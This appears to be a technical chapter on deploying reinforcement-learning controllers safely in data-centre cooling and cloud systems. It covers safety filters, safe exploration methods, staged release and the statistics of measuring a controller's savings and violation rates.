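Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a data centre in which the policy sets the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. The hall must stay at or below 32 °C. Once temperatures settle, the physics gives

$$T = T_{\text{in}} + k\,\frac{P}{f}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the supply temperature, $P$ is the servers' power, $f$ is the airflow and $k$ is a constant that the team fitted to logs.

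Airflow has a nonlinear effect on temperature. Suppose the supply air is at 18 °C and the hall is 8 °C warmer at a flow of 10 kg/s. Halving the flow doubles the difference to 16 °C, so the hall reaches 34 °C. A linear approximation around 10 kg/s predicts a difference of only 12 °C, which would put the hall at a safe 30 °C.

The team compared filters during the first 50 days of training. Only the count of five is exact, because the other counts are calculated from percentages in the paper.

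| Method | Violations | Upper quartile of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | About 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Maximum cooling after each violation | About 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Linear safety layer | About 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Physics, settled temperatures only | About 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Physics, including warming within each period | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The linear layer broke the limit about as often as the penalty, but by much less. The test puts Dalal's method at a disadvantage because Wang's team fitted the linear model to logs of safe operation instead of random actions, but safe logs are what a plant operator usually has. A neural network also did poorly after training on safe logs, although it predicted temperatures to within 0.5 °C after training on random actions that included unsafe states. The physics model extrapolates better because its form also holds at temperatures missing from the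 log.

A harder test used the recorded load of a data centre with 4,000 servers, which could rise within a control period. The penalty method had 3,446 violations and the best filter from the table had 42. A version of the filter that always assumed the steepest rise seen in past data had 18. Assuming this rise increased the site's total power from 81.3 to 82.2 kW, or about 1%, which is a small increase for less than half the violations. But the steepest rise came from only four days of data, so a real surge could exceed it.

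Wang and colleagues say that random changes in load make it hard to guarantee zero violations. They suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone whenever the temperature, measured every second, gets close to the limit. The unit would still work when the filter's model is wrong, provided the temperature sensor is accurate.

### When the filter finds no permitted action

Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. Cooling the plant fast enough to stay within a temperature limit may exceed a rate limit, or a disturbance may push the plant outside the recoverable set. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

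The formula for the linear layer doesn't detect this problem. If the room is already at 26 °C, the formula gives an action of −2. If the lowest possible action is 0, clipping −2 to 0 leaves the room above its limit without alerting the operator that the filter has failed.

One remedy is to choose an emergency action in advance, such as the maximum price and capacity in the GPU cloud, though this is a best effort with no guarantee. Another is to let the solver exceed a limit by $\varepsilon$ at a penalty. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains why the penalty should include a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Suppose each degree above the limit improves the objective by 2. With a penalty of $10\varepsilon^2$, the best choice is $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the solver exceeds the limit slightly even when it could meet it. A penalty of $3\varepsilon$ is always larger than the improvement,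 so the solver exceeds the limit only when it cannot meet it.

Wabersich and Zeilinger combine such a softened problem with slightly tighter limits. Their version always has a solution, and if the model is right, it returns the plant to states where the original filter works.

### Delay

Late measurements also cause errors in a filter's corrections. If the reading of 24 °C is one step old and the room is now at 24.6 °C, the corrected action of 2 takes the room to 25.6 °C even if the estimated effect of the action is right. The filter should first predict the state when the new command will take effect, including the effects of commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect.

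Because capacity changes slowly, the GPU-cloud shield uses the smaller of the current capacity and the capacity expected one step later. GPUs that the policy has ordered but that aren't yet running therefore don't justify a lower price.

The calculation also takes time. Wang's filter needed at most 0.2 seconds to search for a replacement, which hardly matters in a 15-minute period. A predictive filter for a large nonlinear plant must solve a much harder problem, so it needs a deadline after which it uses the stored backup plan.

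### Policies that lean on the filter

In the first room example, every proposal above 2 becomes 2. The policy earns the same reward for proposing 3 or 30, so the reward does not favour the safer proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing* and analyses how it affects learning. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the blocked proposal, or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. If an operator switches it off because of a faulty sensor, the plant depends on a policy that may never have learned the limits.

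A policy trained without the filter can keep driving the system toward a limit while the filter keeps driving it back. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) demonstrates this oscillation, called *chattering*, on a small drone and reduces it with a filter that accounts for more future steps. In a cooling plant, chattering could wear out valves and compressors.

The usual remedy for both problems is to train the policy with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce long-run performance. An optimal policy for the filtered plant, run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit. In the paper's simulated tests, training with the filter caused no violations, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of training without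 it.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the system out of the largest recoverable set and no others. It also assumes that training starts inside that set and that the filter never changes. A filter with a generous safety margin blocks some useful actions, so the result no longer applies in full. The result also doesn't cover a filter if engineers retrain its model every day, as BCOOLER's team did.

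Training with the filter still worked better in the experiments. In *FAITH* (2026), leaving the filter's effects out of training lowered the reward and made the system slightly less safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

A penalty for each correction gives the policy a further reason to stay away from the limits. In drone experiments, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) varied this penalty:

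| Training method | Violations during training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, two versions | 47.7% and 14.3% | 263.5 and 311.7 |
| Filter, small penalty | 11.9% | 314.2 |
| Filter, medium penalty | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| Filter, large penalty | 2.7% | 305.5 |

The largest penalty gave the fewest violations but reduced return somewhat, and no version prevented every violation. Results varied widely over five trials, so the difference between 14.3% and 11.9% means little.

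Operators can measure how much a policy depends on its filter by running it in a simulator with the filter switched off. If the policy then breaks limits every hour, a single software fault in the filter could put the plant at risk.

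## Exploring on the live system

A safety filter can block only actions whose effects it can predict, and the effects of some actions are unknown until they are tried on the plant. Suppose two plants with identical records have always run their supply water at 7 °C, and a policy proposes 9 °C. The change would save energy in one plant and overheat the server room in the other. A learner that has only the records must treat both plants alike, so it either tries 9 °C in both and overheats the server room, or never tries it and gives up the saving.

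In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) call safe exploration hopeless without assumptions. Every method of exploring on a live system therefore relies on something the operator already knows.

| Method | What the operator must know | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Guided start | An incumbent controller that works acceptably | Harm in early training |
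| Small steps | Settings that work now, and that similar settings work similarly | The size of each change |
| Bounded random exploration | A safe range for each command | Each command |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | One safe setting, and how fast results can change | The result of every trial |
| Conservative exploration | How well the incumbent performs | The total loss so far |

### What unguided learning costs

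Before designing AWARE, Qiu and colleagues measured the downsides of learning from scratch. They had RL agents manage 16 cloud workloads, such as image processing, data compression and web serving, and compared the results with those of Kubernetes' rule-based autoscalers on the same workloads. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running applications on a cluster. One autoscaler changes the number of copies of a program, and the other changes each copy's processor and memory limits. Each episode lasted 100 decisions.

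| Episodes | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLO violations, as a multiple of the autoscalers' | 56.1 | 22.2 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Processor utilisation, relative to the autoscalers | −32% | −43% | −22% | −10% |
| Memory utilisation, relative to the autoscalers | −29% | −31% | −27% | −8% |

The autoscalers had five violations per 100 episodes, so the agents had about 280 in their first 100. If the autoscalers' rate stayed the same, the agents caused about 500 violations over the 400 episodes, compared with 20 for the autoscalers. The agents also used the hardware less efficiently throughout, so customers lost out and the provider saved nothing. The agents took about 400 episodes to become better than the rule-based autoscalers.

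### Letting the incumbent go first

AWARE avoids much of the harm from exploring on the live system by leaving the Kubernetes autoscalers in control at first. The agent trains on records of their decisions, restricted to actions similar to those in the records. When the average reward reaches a threshold, the agent takes over and continues to learn from its own actions.

In 100 comparisons, agents with this guided start caused 16.9 times fewer SLO violations before training converged than agents without it. They also had 48% higher processor utilisation and 39% higher memory utilisation. These results come from a different test from the one in the table, so dividing 56 by 16.9 doesn't give the guided agents' violations relative to the autoscalers'.

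Qiu and colleagues intend the agent to take over from the autoscalers once it matches their performance. But the autoscalers make the decisions until then, so the measured rewards are theirs. When the researchers set the reward threshold for the handover above the autoscalers' average of about 130, the agent never took over. The handover rule therefore seems to check that the autoscalers are doing well, which is weak evidence that the agent will. An operator could also compare the agent's proposals with the autoscalers' actions before the handover.

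The tests were also far from full production. The unguided agents ran on five rented machines with four processor cores each. The test of the guided start used 11 larger servers and synthetic applications that the team assembled from parts of the same 16 workloads. The request patterns came from two weeks of real Microsoft Azure traffic, but no customers were using the applications. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their applications may not cover all cloud workloads.

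A guided start also leaves some of the risk for later, because the agent still has to try the settings that the incumbent never used.

### Small steps around the current settings

*OPPerTune* (Somashekar, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that tunes applications at Microsoft while they run. The service changes settings such as memory limits and the number of worker processes, waits an hour or a day, and then receives one number as its reward, such as the negative of the response time.

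For numerical settings, the algorithm keeps a list $w$ of the best values so far. In each round it picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, runs the application at $w + \epsilon u$ and measures the reward $r$. It then updates

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\, r\, u$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the trial step and $\eta$ sets how fast it learns. Suppose a memory limit, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is at 0.5, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$. A trial at 0.6 that earns a reward of 0.9 moves the limit up by 0.09. A trial at 0.4 that earns 0.7 moves it down by 0.07. Both trials are equally likely, so on average the limit rises by 0.01 per round, towards the better results. Any single round can still move it the wrong way.

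This method needs only one measurement per round. Somashekar and colleagues prefer it to ordinary Bayesian optimisation because changing traffic prevents them from testing several settings under the same conditions.

The algorithm has no safety constraint. It implicitly assumes that a setting close to a good one is also acceptable, which is often untrue of software. A program that needs 2.0 GB of memory may run well with a limit of 2.1 GB and crash with 1.9 GB. Some settings, such as the rule for deleting old data from a cache, have no neighbouring values. For these the algorithm learns a probability for each combination of options, but in a fraction $\epsilon$ of rounds it picks a combination at random, however bad. Somashekar and colleagues conjecture but haven't proved that the algorithm converges for certain kinds of reward.

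Applying a new setting can interrupt the service even if the setting itself is harmless. The web server Nginx can change its number of worker processes without downtime, but changing how the database MongoDB compresses data requires a restart and about eight seconds of downtime. One Linux setting requires rebooting the whole machine. OPPerTune can delay such changes until scheduled maintenance.

It can also tune fewer settings. In a test deployment, it changes one setting at a time and ranks the settings by their effect on the reward. The team tried this on a benchmark social network with 217 settings, at 2,800 requests per second. Latency here is the time within which 95% of requests finish.

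| Settings tuned | Latency | Restarts per round |
|---|---|---|
| All 217 | 17.9 ms | 29 |
| The 50 with the largest effect | 19.2 ms | 20 |
| Only those that need no restart | 24.5 ms | – |

With 50 settings, the algorithm also needed only 30 rounds instead of 50. Together with fewer restarts per round, this lowers the total from about 1,450 restarts to 600. Avoiding restarts altogether made responses 37% slower than tuning every setting.

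Microsoft also used OPPerTune on two production clusters that prepare data for machine learning. The service tuned seven settings for each type of job over two weeks in late 2022, and the team measured the results over the following week.

| Average time to complete an experiment | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 105.9 min | 36.7 min |
| Rules the developers had refined over months | 42.4 min | 34.5 min |
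| OPPerTune | 39.0 min | 32.7 min |

The developers had already achieved most of the large gain in Cluster 1 by hand. OPPerTune did significantly better than their rules only in Cluster 2, by about 5%. But it needed only two weeks and 90 reward measurements, while the developers had needed months. The figures leave out any jobs that poor trial settings slowed down during those two weeks. Exploring is also relatively low-risk in data preparation, because a bad setting delays an engineer's results but doesn't cause a failure for a customer.

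### Three hours of random exploration

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, explored much more openly on a server floor in a large data centre, but only for three hours. The floor had dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. Every 30 seconds, the software changed each fan speed and valve opening $u$ by a random amount:

$$u_{t+1} = \min\left(u_{\max},\ \max\left(u_{\min},\ u_t + v_t\right)\right), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

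The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ came from records of past operation, and $\Delta$ capped the size of each change to protect the equipment. For a floor without such records, the team suggests starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

Limits on commands don't guarantee that the temperature stays within bounds, since all the fans near an aisle could slow down at once. But the commands to each unit varied independently, so the changes tended to cancel out where several units cooled the same aisle.

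The team fitted a linear model to the 360 steps and used it for predictive control. Three hours were enough partly because the engineers built the floor's layout into the model. They made each temperature depend only on nearby units and used the same coefficients for identical parts of the floor.

They also trained the same kind of model on two other datasets and ran each version for about a day. One dataset was a week of logs from the PID controllers, with 56 times as much data. Control using the model trained on these logs cost 3 to 12% more, depending on the water temperature and server load. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could learn that relationship instead of the effect of the valves.

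The other set came from three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best under its current model. Control based on this set cost 18 to 31% more than control based on random exploration. A controller that always acts this way may never collect the data that would correct its model.

The new controller cut the cost of cooling the floor by 6% compared with the PID controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by 9% when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low. The comparison used about a day of data from the new controller and a week from the PID controllers, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate needs longer tests.

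### Growing a safe set from one safe setting

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* aims to keep the result of every trial within a limit. Sui and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, SafeOpt. It needs at least one setting that the operator knows is safe and a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which is an upper bound on how much the result can change per unit change in the setting.

SafeOpt models the unknown result with a *Gaussian process*. For every setting $x$, this statistical model gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near settings already tried and larger far from them. The algorithm calculates a cautious estimate $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. A new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

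$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable result.

Suppose the result is the margin between a room's temperature and its limit, so $h$ is 0. At a supply-water temperature of 7 °C, the cautious estimate of the margin is 1.2 °C. The engineers are sure that the margin shrinks by at most 0.8 °C for each degree the water warms. Settings up to 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 °C warmer are then safe, so SafeOpt may try 8.5 °C. If the cautious estimate there is 0.6 °C, the safe set grows by another 0.75 °C, to 9.25 °C. The steps get shorter as the room approaches its limit.

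SafeOpt looks within the safe set for settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set, and tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach.

SafeOpt may be unable to reach the best setting overall. For example, if a fan vibrates dangerously at medium speeds, SafeOpt can't get from the safe low speeds to the safe high ones. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem, but it makes stronger assumptions about the settings that the operator knows to be safe at the start.

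The proof also assumes that each trial has no lasting effect on the next. SafeOpt therefore suits tuning a few setpoints or PID gains, with enough time for the plant to settle after each change. Weather is a further problem because a setting that was safe in March may be unsafe in July. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds an allowance for change over time. If the margin in the example could shrink by 0.3 °C before the next trial, the first step would be at most 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 °C.

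### How practical use voids the guarantee

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process's confidence interval contains the true result, which depends on $\beta$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a valid choice that a computer can evaluate:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I + \frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right)\right)}$$

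$R$ is a bound on the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the model, $K_t$ describes how similar the settings tried so far are to one another, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's *norm*, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew to be 10:

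| Choice of $\beta$ | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the correct norm, 10 | 0 |
| Formula with an incorrect norm, 2.5 | 1,338 |

With a norm of 10, the formula gives a $\beta$ of at least 10, so fixing $\beta$ at 2 makes the interval less than a fifth as wide as the proof requires. The incorrect norm led to violations in 13% of runs, although $\delta$ was 1%.

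These rates come from one function, with a safety limit only slightly below its average value, so a large share of the settings was probably unsafe. In a related test with 100 functions, a constant of 2 gave an invalid interval 27% of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions. An operator who has used the constant successfully on one plant therefore has little evidence that it will work on another.

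The formula doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how to derive $B$ from what engineers know about a plant. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too low a value can lead to unsafe trials, while too high a value makes the search overly cautious. It estimates the norm from data instead. But there is hardly any data before the first trials, which also have to be safe.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a replacement called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. After measuring a result $y$ at setting $x$, the algorithm adds every setting $x'$ that satisfies

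$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. If the measured margin is 1.5 °C and the error is at most 0.3 °C, the true margin is at least 1.2 °C. Water up to 1.5 °C warmer is then safe, as before. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can waste trials but can't cause a violation. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this holds with certainty. LoSBO explored well in the team's simulations, but it has no proof that it will find a good setting.

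Its safety now depends entirely on two numbers, $L$ and $E$. If the margin shrinks by 1.2 °C per degree instead of 0.8, warming the water by 1.5 °C could require a margin of 1.8 °C when only 1.2 °C is available. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the true $L$ and $E$ are also unknown, and that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply in effect that engineers can at least reason about a slope. They may be able to derive one from physics or a detailed simulation, though they have to judge in each case whether to trust it. This is an advantage for a cooling plant, but less useful for software, where a tiny change in a setting can stop a program altogether.

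### Tuning a live database

Databases have many settings of that kind. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) tested two earlier tuning programs on a standard MySQL workload, one based on Bayesian optimisation and one on RL. Between 50 and 70% of the configurations the programs tried were worse than the default. The database also hung twice because the programs had assigned it more memory than the machine had.

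Database tuning programs normally experiment on a copy of the database, where a hang does no harm. But a copy costs money, and its workload soon goes out of date. When Zhang and colleagues applied the best configurations to a gradually changing workload, the configurations became worse than the default after 75 minutes.

The team's own program, OnlineTune, works on the live database. By default it chooses a new configuration every three minutes:

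1. It describes the current queries and data as a list of numbers and selects a Gaussian process trained under similar conditions.
2. It considers only configurations close to the best one found so far. This region grows after a series of successes.
3. It discards configurations whose cautious performance estimate is below the default's performance.
4. It discards those that break rules written by database experts.
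5. It then tries either the most promising remaining configuration or one near the edge of the safe region.

OnlineTune made 91.0 to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations than earlier methods. If an earlier method made 480 recommendations a day and 60% were unsafe, OnlineTune would reduce the number of unsafe ones from 288 to between 1 and 26. "Unsafe" here includes any configuration slower than the default, so most unsafe recommendations may do little harm.

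A hang is much worse, and a smooth statistical model is unlikely to predict one. The experts' rules can prevent it, because anyone can add up the memory settings and compare the total with the machine's memory. OnlineTune relaxes rules that appear to exclude good configurations. This makes sense for rules of thumb, but operators should exempt rules about physical limits from this.

Tuning programs still often lack such protection. *AgenticDB* (2026), which presents a framework for configuring databases, criticises earlier methods for doing too little to check configurations and recover from failures.

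### A budget for losses

Sometimes the operator can accept a bad day as long as the total loss stays small. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. They require that, after every round $t$,

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\, t\, b$$

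where $b$ is the incumbent's average reward per round, $m_1$ to $m_t$ are the average rewards of the options used in each round so far, and $\alpha$ is the permitted loss, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the *budget*, which must never become negative.

Suppose the current version earns $100 a day and the company needs only $90. Each day the current version runs adds $10 to the budget for trials. A new version might earn nothing, so a one-day trial could cost $90 of that budget. The Conservative UCB algorithm therefore runs the current version for nine days and tries the new one on day 10.

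Suppose the new version does well, and the algorithm is now confident that it earns at least $40 a day on average. Valuing the trial at this cautious estimate leaves a budget of $40. Another trial could cost $50, so the algorithm runs the incumbent on day 11, which raises the budget to $50, and tries the new version again on day 12. If the cautious estimate then rises to $60, the algorithm revalues both trials at $60 each, which brings the budget to $40. A third trial could cost only $30, so the algorithm can run it immediately. Once the cautious estimate exceeds $90, the new version no longer uses up any budget.

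A simpler method would run the incumbent until the budget covers all the losses that learning could cause, then start exploring. Wu and colleagues prove that this leads to much larger losses in the worst case, because it multiplies the losses from learning, while Conservative UCB adds only a limited amount to them.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also studies a version that checks the budget only at fixed checkpoints. The algorithm can explore more freely, but the budget can be negative between checkpoints. That may suit a company that reports its results quarterly, but not one that needs the cash every day.

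The rule limits only the total, so unused budget accumulates. After a year with the incumbent, the company in the example would have a budget of $3,650, enough for 40 consecutive days with no revenue. An operator can prevent this by capping the budget or resetting it every month.

The method also assumes that a trial has a known worst result and no lasting effects. A day's lost revenue meets both conditions, but a broken compressor doesn't. For a cooling plant, a budget is a sensible way to limit the extra energy used for exploration, provided a separate safety filter enforces the temperature limits and protects the machines.

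## Releasing the controller in stages and measuring its effect

An operator who has a trained policy, a safety filter and a budget for exploration still has to decide how much of the plant the policy may control, and when. Operators usually widen the policy's control in stages and write down the condition for passing each stage before that stage starts. This table gives an example for a cooling plant with five-minute control steps.

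| Stage | What the policy controls | Example of a condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing. It receives recorded data. | Engineers can explain every large difference from the incumbent, including in the hottest week on record |
| Advice | Nothing directly. Operators carry out the proposals they accept. | In the last 200 proposals, operators rejected none as unsafe |
| Shadow mode | Nothing. Software logs its choices. | 30 days with at most eight missing or invalid commands out of 8,640 |
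| Canary release | A small part of the system | No more violations than under the incumbent, and every practice handover worked |
| Wider control | More of the system, in steps | A measured saving over a well-tuned incumbent |

The right numbers depend on the plant. Operators should set them in advance, because a team that has worked on a controller for a year will be tempted to excuse a week of poor results.

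*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, recommends a similar progression. It advises operators to test an AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant.

### Advice to operators

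People who know the plant can catch strange proposals that no automatic check covers, but they can't keep up with a fast controller. BCOOLER chose 12 settings every five minutes, or 3,456 a day. Having people review proposals therefore suits slow decisions, such as the valve changes at ENEOS's plant, or a sample of a fast controller's proposals.

The results of accepted proposals can also be misleading. Suppose operators accept 60 proposals that save energy and reject 40 that would have overheated a room. The plant's records then show 60 successes, but under automatic control the policy would have carried out all 100. The rejections and the reasons for them are therefore the most useful data from this stage. A very high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since operators may have stopped reading the proposals.

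### What shadow mode can't show

In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and chooses an action at every step, while the existing controller runs the plant. This reveals faults that a replay of clean records misses, such as a sensor that drops out or a command that arrives too late. It also shows how often the safety filter would intervene, and lets engineers test the policy's prediction model by comparing its forecast for each of the existing controller's actions with what happened next.

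Shadow mode carries less risk than advice, so some operators may prefer to run it first. But it can't show the effect of actions that the plant never took. Suppose the incumbent supplies water at 7 °C and the policy would choose 9 °C, which warms the server room by 0.2 °C per step. In shadow mode the water stays at 7 °C and the room at 22 °C, so the policy proposes 9 °C at every step, and each proposal looks harmless. If the policy had been in control, the room would have reached 24 °C after ten steps, and the log contains no example of what the policy does at that temperature.

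The same problem can make a good policy look bad. A policy designed to cool a building before a hot afternoon may propose extra cooling all morning because the existing controller never provides it.

Rawat explains that interpreting logged data causally assumes, among other things, that each observed outcome resulted from the action actually taken. In a shadow log, the incumbent controller always takes that action. The log therefore gives direct evidence about the learned policy only at steps where the two controllers agree, and at those steps the policy saves nothing over the incumbent. The two also rarely agree for long, so importance weighting fails over a whole day too.

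### The canary release

A canary release gives the policy real control over a small part of the system, which limits the damage it can do. In a cloud service, that part can be a random 1% of requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the miss rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

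requests. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, that is about 43,000. A service with 1,000 requests a second sends that many to a 1% canary in about 70 minutes. But requests in the same minute tend to be slow together, and the hardest hour may come in the evening, so a full week is a more sensible test.

Cooling units share air and water, so units still under the existing controller can mask errors made by the new policy. In the data centre that Zhan and colleagues studied, the policy first controlled four units per room. Suppose a room has 11 equal units and the policy's four each deliver 10% less cooling. The other seven, still under PID control, can hold the temperature by each delivering about 6% more. Once the policy controls all 11, no PID-controlled units are left to make up the shortfall, so engineers should treat each extension as a new test. They should also measure the whole room, because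 extra fan power on the seven units offsets part of the energy saved on the four.

If a plant has no duplicate equipment, operators can limit the canary release to a narrow range of settings or to the hours when an engineer is on site.

### Measuring an effect when the plant is one unit

A single plant can't run two controllers at once, so in a *switchback test* they take turns, as they did on alternate days at BCOOLER's sites. Frequent turns expose both controllers to similar weather, equipment and staff, which comparing one month with the next does not. Engineers should also randomise the order within each pair of periods, because with strictly alternating 12-hour periods, for example, one controller would get all the nights.

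Each controller also starts with the plant in the state the other left it in, a problem known as *carry-over*. In the simplest model, the share of the previous controller's effect that remains after time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time the plant takes to settle most of the way. If $\tau$ is 20 minutes, dropping the first two hours of each period removes nearly all of the carry-over. If thick concrete raises $\tau$ to 12 hours, 85% of the effect remains after two hours, and it takes 36 hours to fall to 5%.

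Carry-over can inflate the measured saving. Suppose the incumbent uses 100 units of energy a day and the policy would use 95 if it ran all the time. If the two controllers alternate daily, the policy also lets the walls warm up on its days, which saves another 3 units, and the incumbent uses 3 extra units the next day to cool them. The test then compares 92 units with 103 and shows a saving of 10.7%, more than twice the true 5%.

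Longer periods reduce this bias but make the estimate less precise. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 6% after adjusting for weather. Over 90 alternating days, the margin of error on the saving is about 2.5 percentage points. With four-day periods and the first day of each dropped, the margin is between 2.9 and 5 points, depending on how similar the days within a period are. Engineers can check whether they have dropped enough data by plotting the estimated saving against the time since the last switch. If the estimate is still changing at the end of each period, the periods are too short.

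Even with many periods, one controller may get more hot days. Engineers can compare only hours with similar weather and load, or fit a model such as

$$E_t = b_0 + b_1 T_t + b_2 L_t + \delta P_t + \text{error}$$

where $E_t$ is energy use, $T_t$ is outdoor temperature, $L_t$ is load, and $P_t$ is 1 when the policy is in control and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $\delta$ is the policy's effect. The adjustment should use quantities that the controller can't change, such as outdoor temperature and the servers' power. A building's cooling load is less suitable, because it falls when a controller lets the rooms get warmer.

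Leaving out the hours when the policy hands control back can also overstate its saving. Suppose that under the incumbent controller the plant uses 100 kW for 22 hours a day and 200 kW for two hot hours. The policy saves 5% in the 22 hours and returns control to the incumbent for the two hot hours. The plant averages 95 kW while the policy is in control, which looks like a 12% saving against the incumbent's full-day average of 108 kW. If all 24 hours count towards the controller that was scheduled to run, the saving is about 4%.

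The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these adjustments. In one of Microsoft's clusters, most of OPPerTune's gain over the starting settings disappeared when it was compared with the developers' own rules. In a fair test, people who know the plant first tune the existing controller, and then both controllers stay unchanged until the test ends. If the policy saves energy in a way that people can copy, such as using colder condenser water, engineers can add that to the rules and test the improved rules as a third controller. Any saving the policy achieves beyond that of the improved rules is the benefit of keeping it in control.

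### What a clean record proves

Suppose each hour has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ hours without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 2,000 hours without a violation, about the length of Zhan and colleagues' record, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.0015 per hour, or 13 violations in a year of continuous running. Showing that violations happen less than once a year would take about three years of continuous running without one.

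A clean record is also weak evidence that a policy is as safe as the incumbent. If the incumbent causes one violation a year, a policy that causes ten times as many would average 2.3 in 2,000 hours but still have a 10% chance of causing none.

Hours in a real plant aren't independent, because a heat wave or a faulty pump can affect hundreds in a row. If all the hours in a week share the same conditions, 2,000 hours amount to only 12 independent weeks. The formula then allows violations in up to 22% of weeks, or about 11 weeks a year, and each of those weeks could include many hours of violation. At ten hours per bad week, the total would be about 115 hours a year, compared with the earlier count of 13. Running two rooms side by side for 1,000 hours doesn't help much, since both get the same weather.

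The formula also doesn't cover conditions that the test didn't include, so a clean record from October to December gives no bound for August. Operators can learn more from the same hours by recording how close each day came to the limit. A record in which the room always stayed at least 2 °C below the limit is more reassuring than one with several days at 0.1 °C below it, although neither shows what would happen with a new kind of fault.

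### A measured release gate

If the policy keeps learning, the operator must decide whether to release each new version. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated two-armed robot to test two ways of automating that decision.

The first was a *promotion gate*. It ran the new and current versions for 30 fresh episodes each, and released the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current one's. The second was a *rollback detector*, used without the gate. Every new version went live, and the software restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

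The team made four training runs of 13 rounds with each method. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its networks.

| | Gate | Rollback detector | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions caught | 12 of 12, before release | 9 of 12, after release | – |
| Average drop in reward in those rounds | None | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Undamaged versions rejected or withdrawn | 22.5% | None | – |

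The gate's perfect score on the damaged versions means little, because the researchers had chosen enough noise to push them well past its threshold, reducing their reward by 16% to 36%. The 22.5% rejection rate for versions without added noise is more informative, but training alone can make a version worse, so some of those rejections may have been correct. The rate also varied from 0% in two runs to 40% and 50% in the others.

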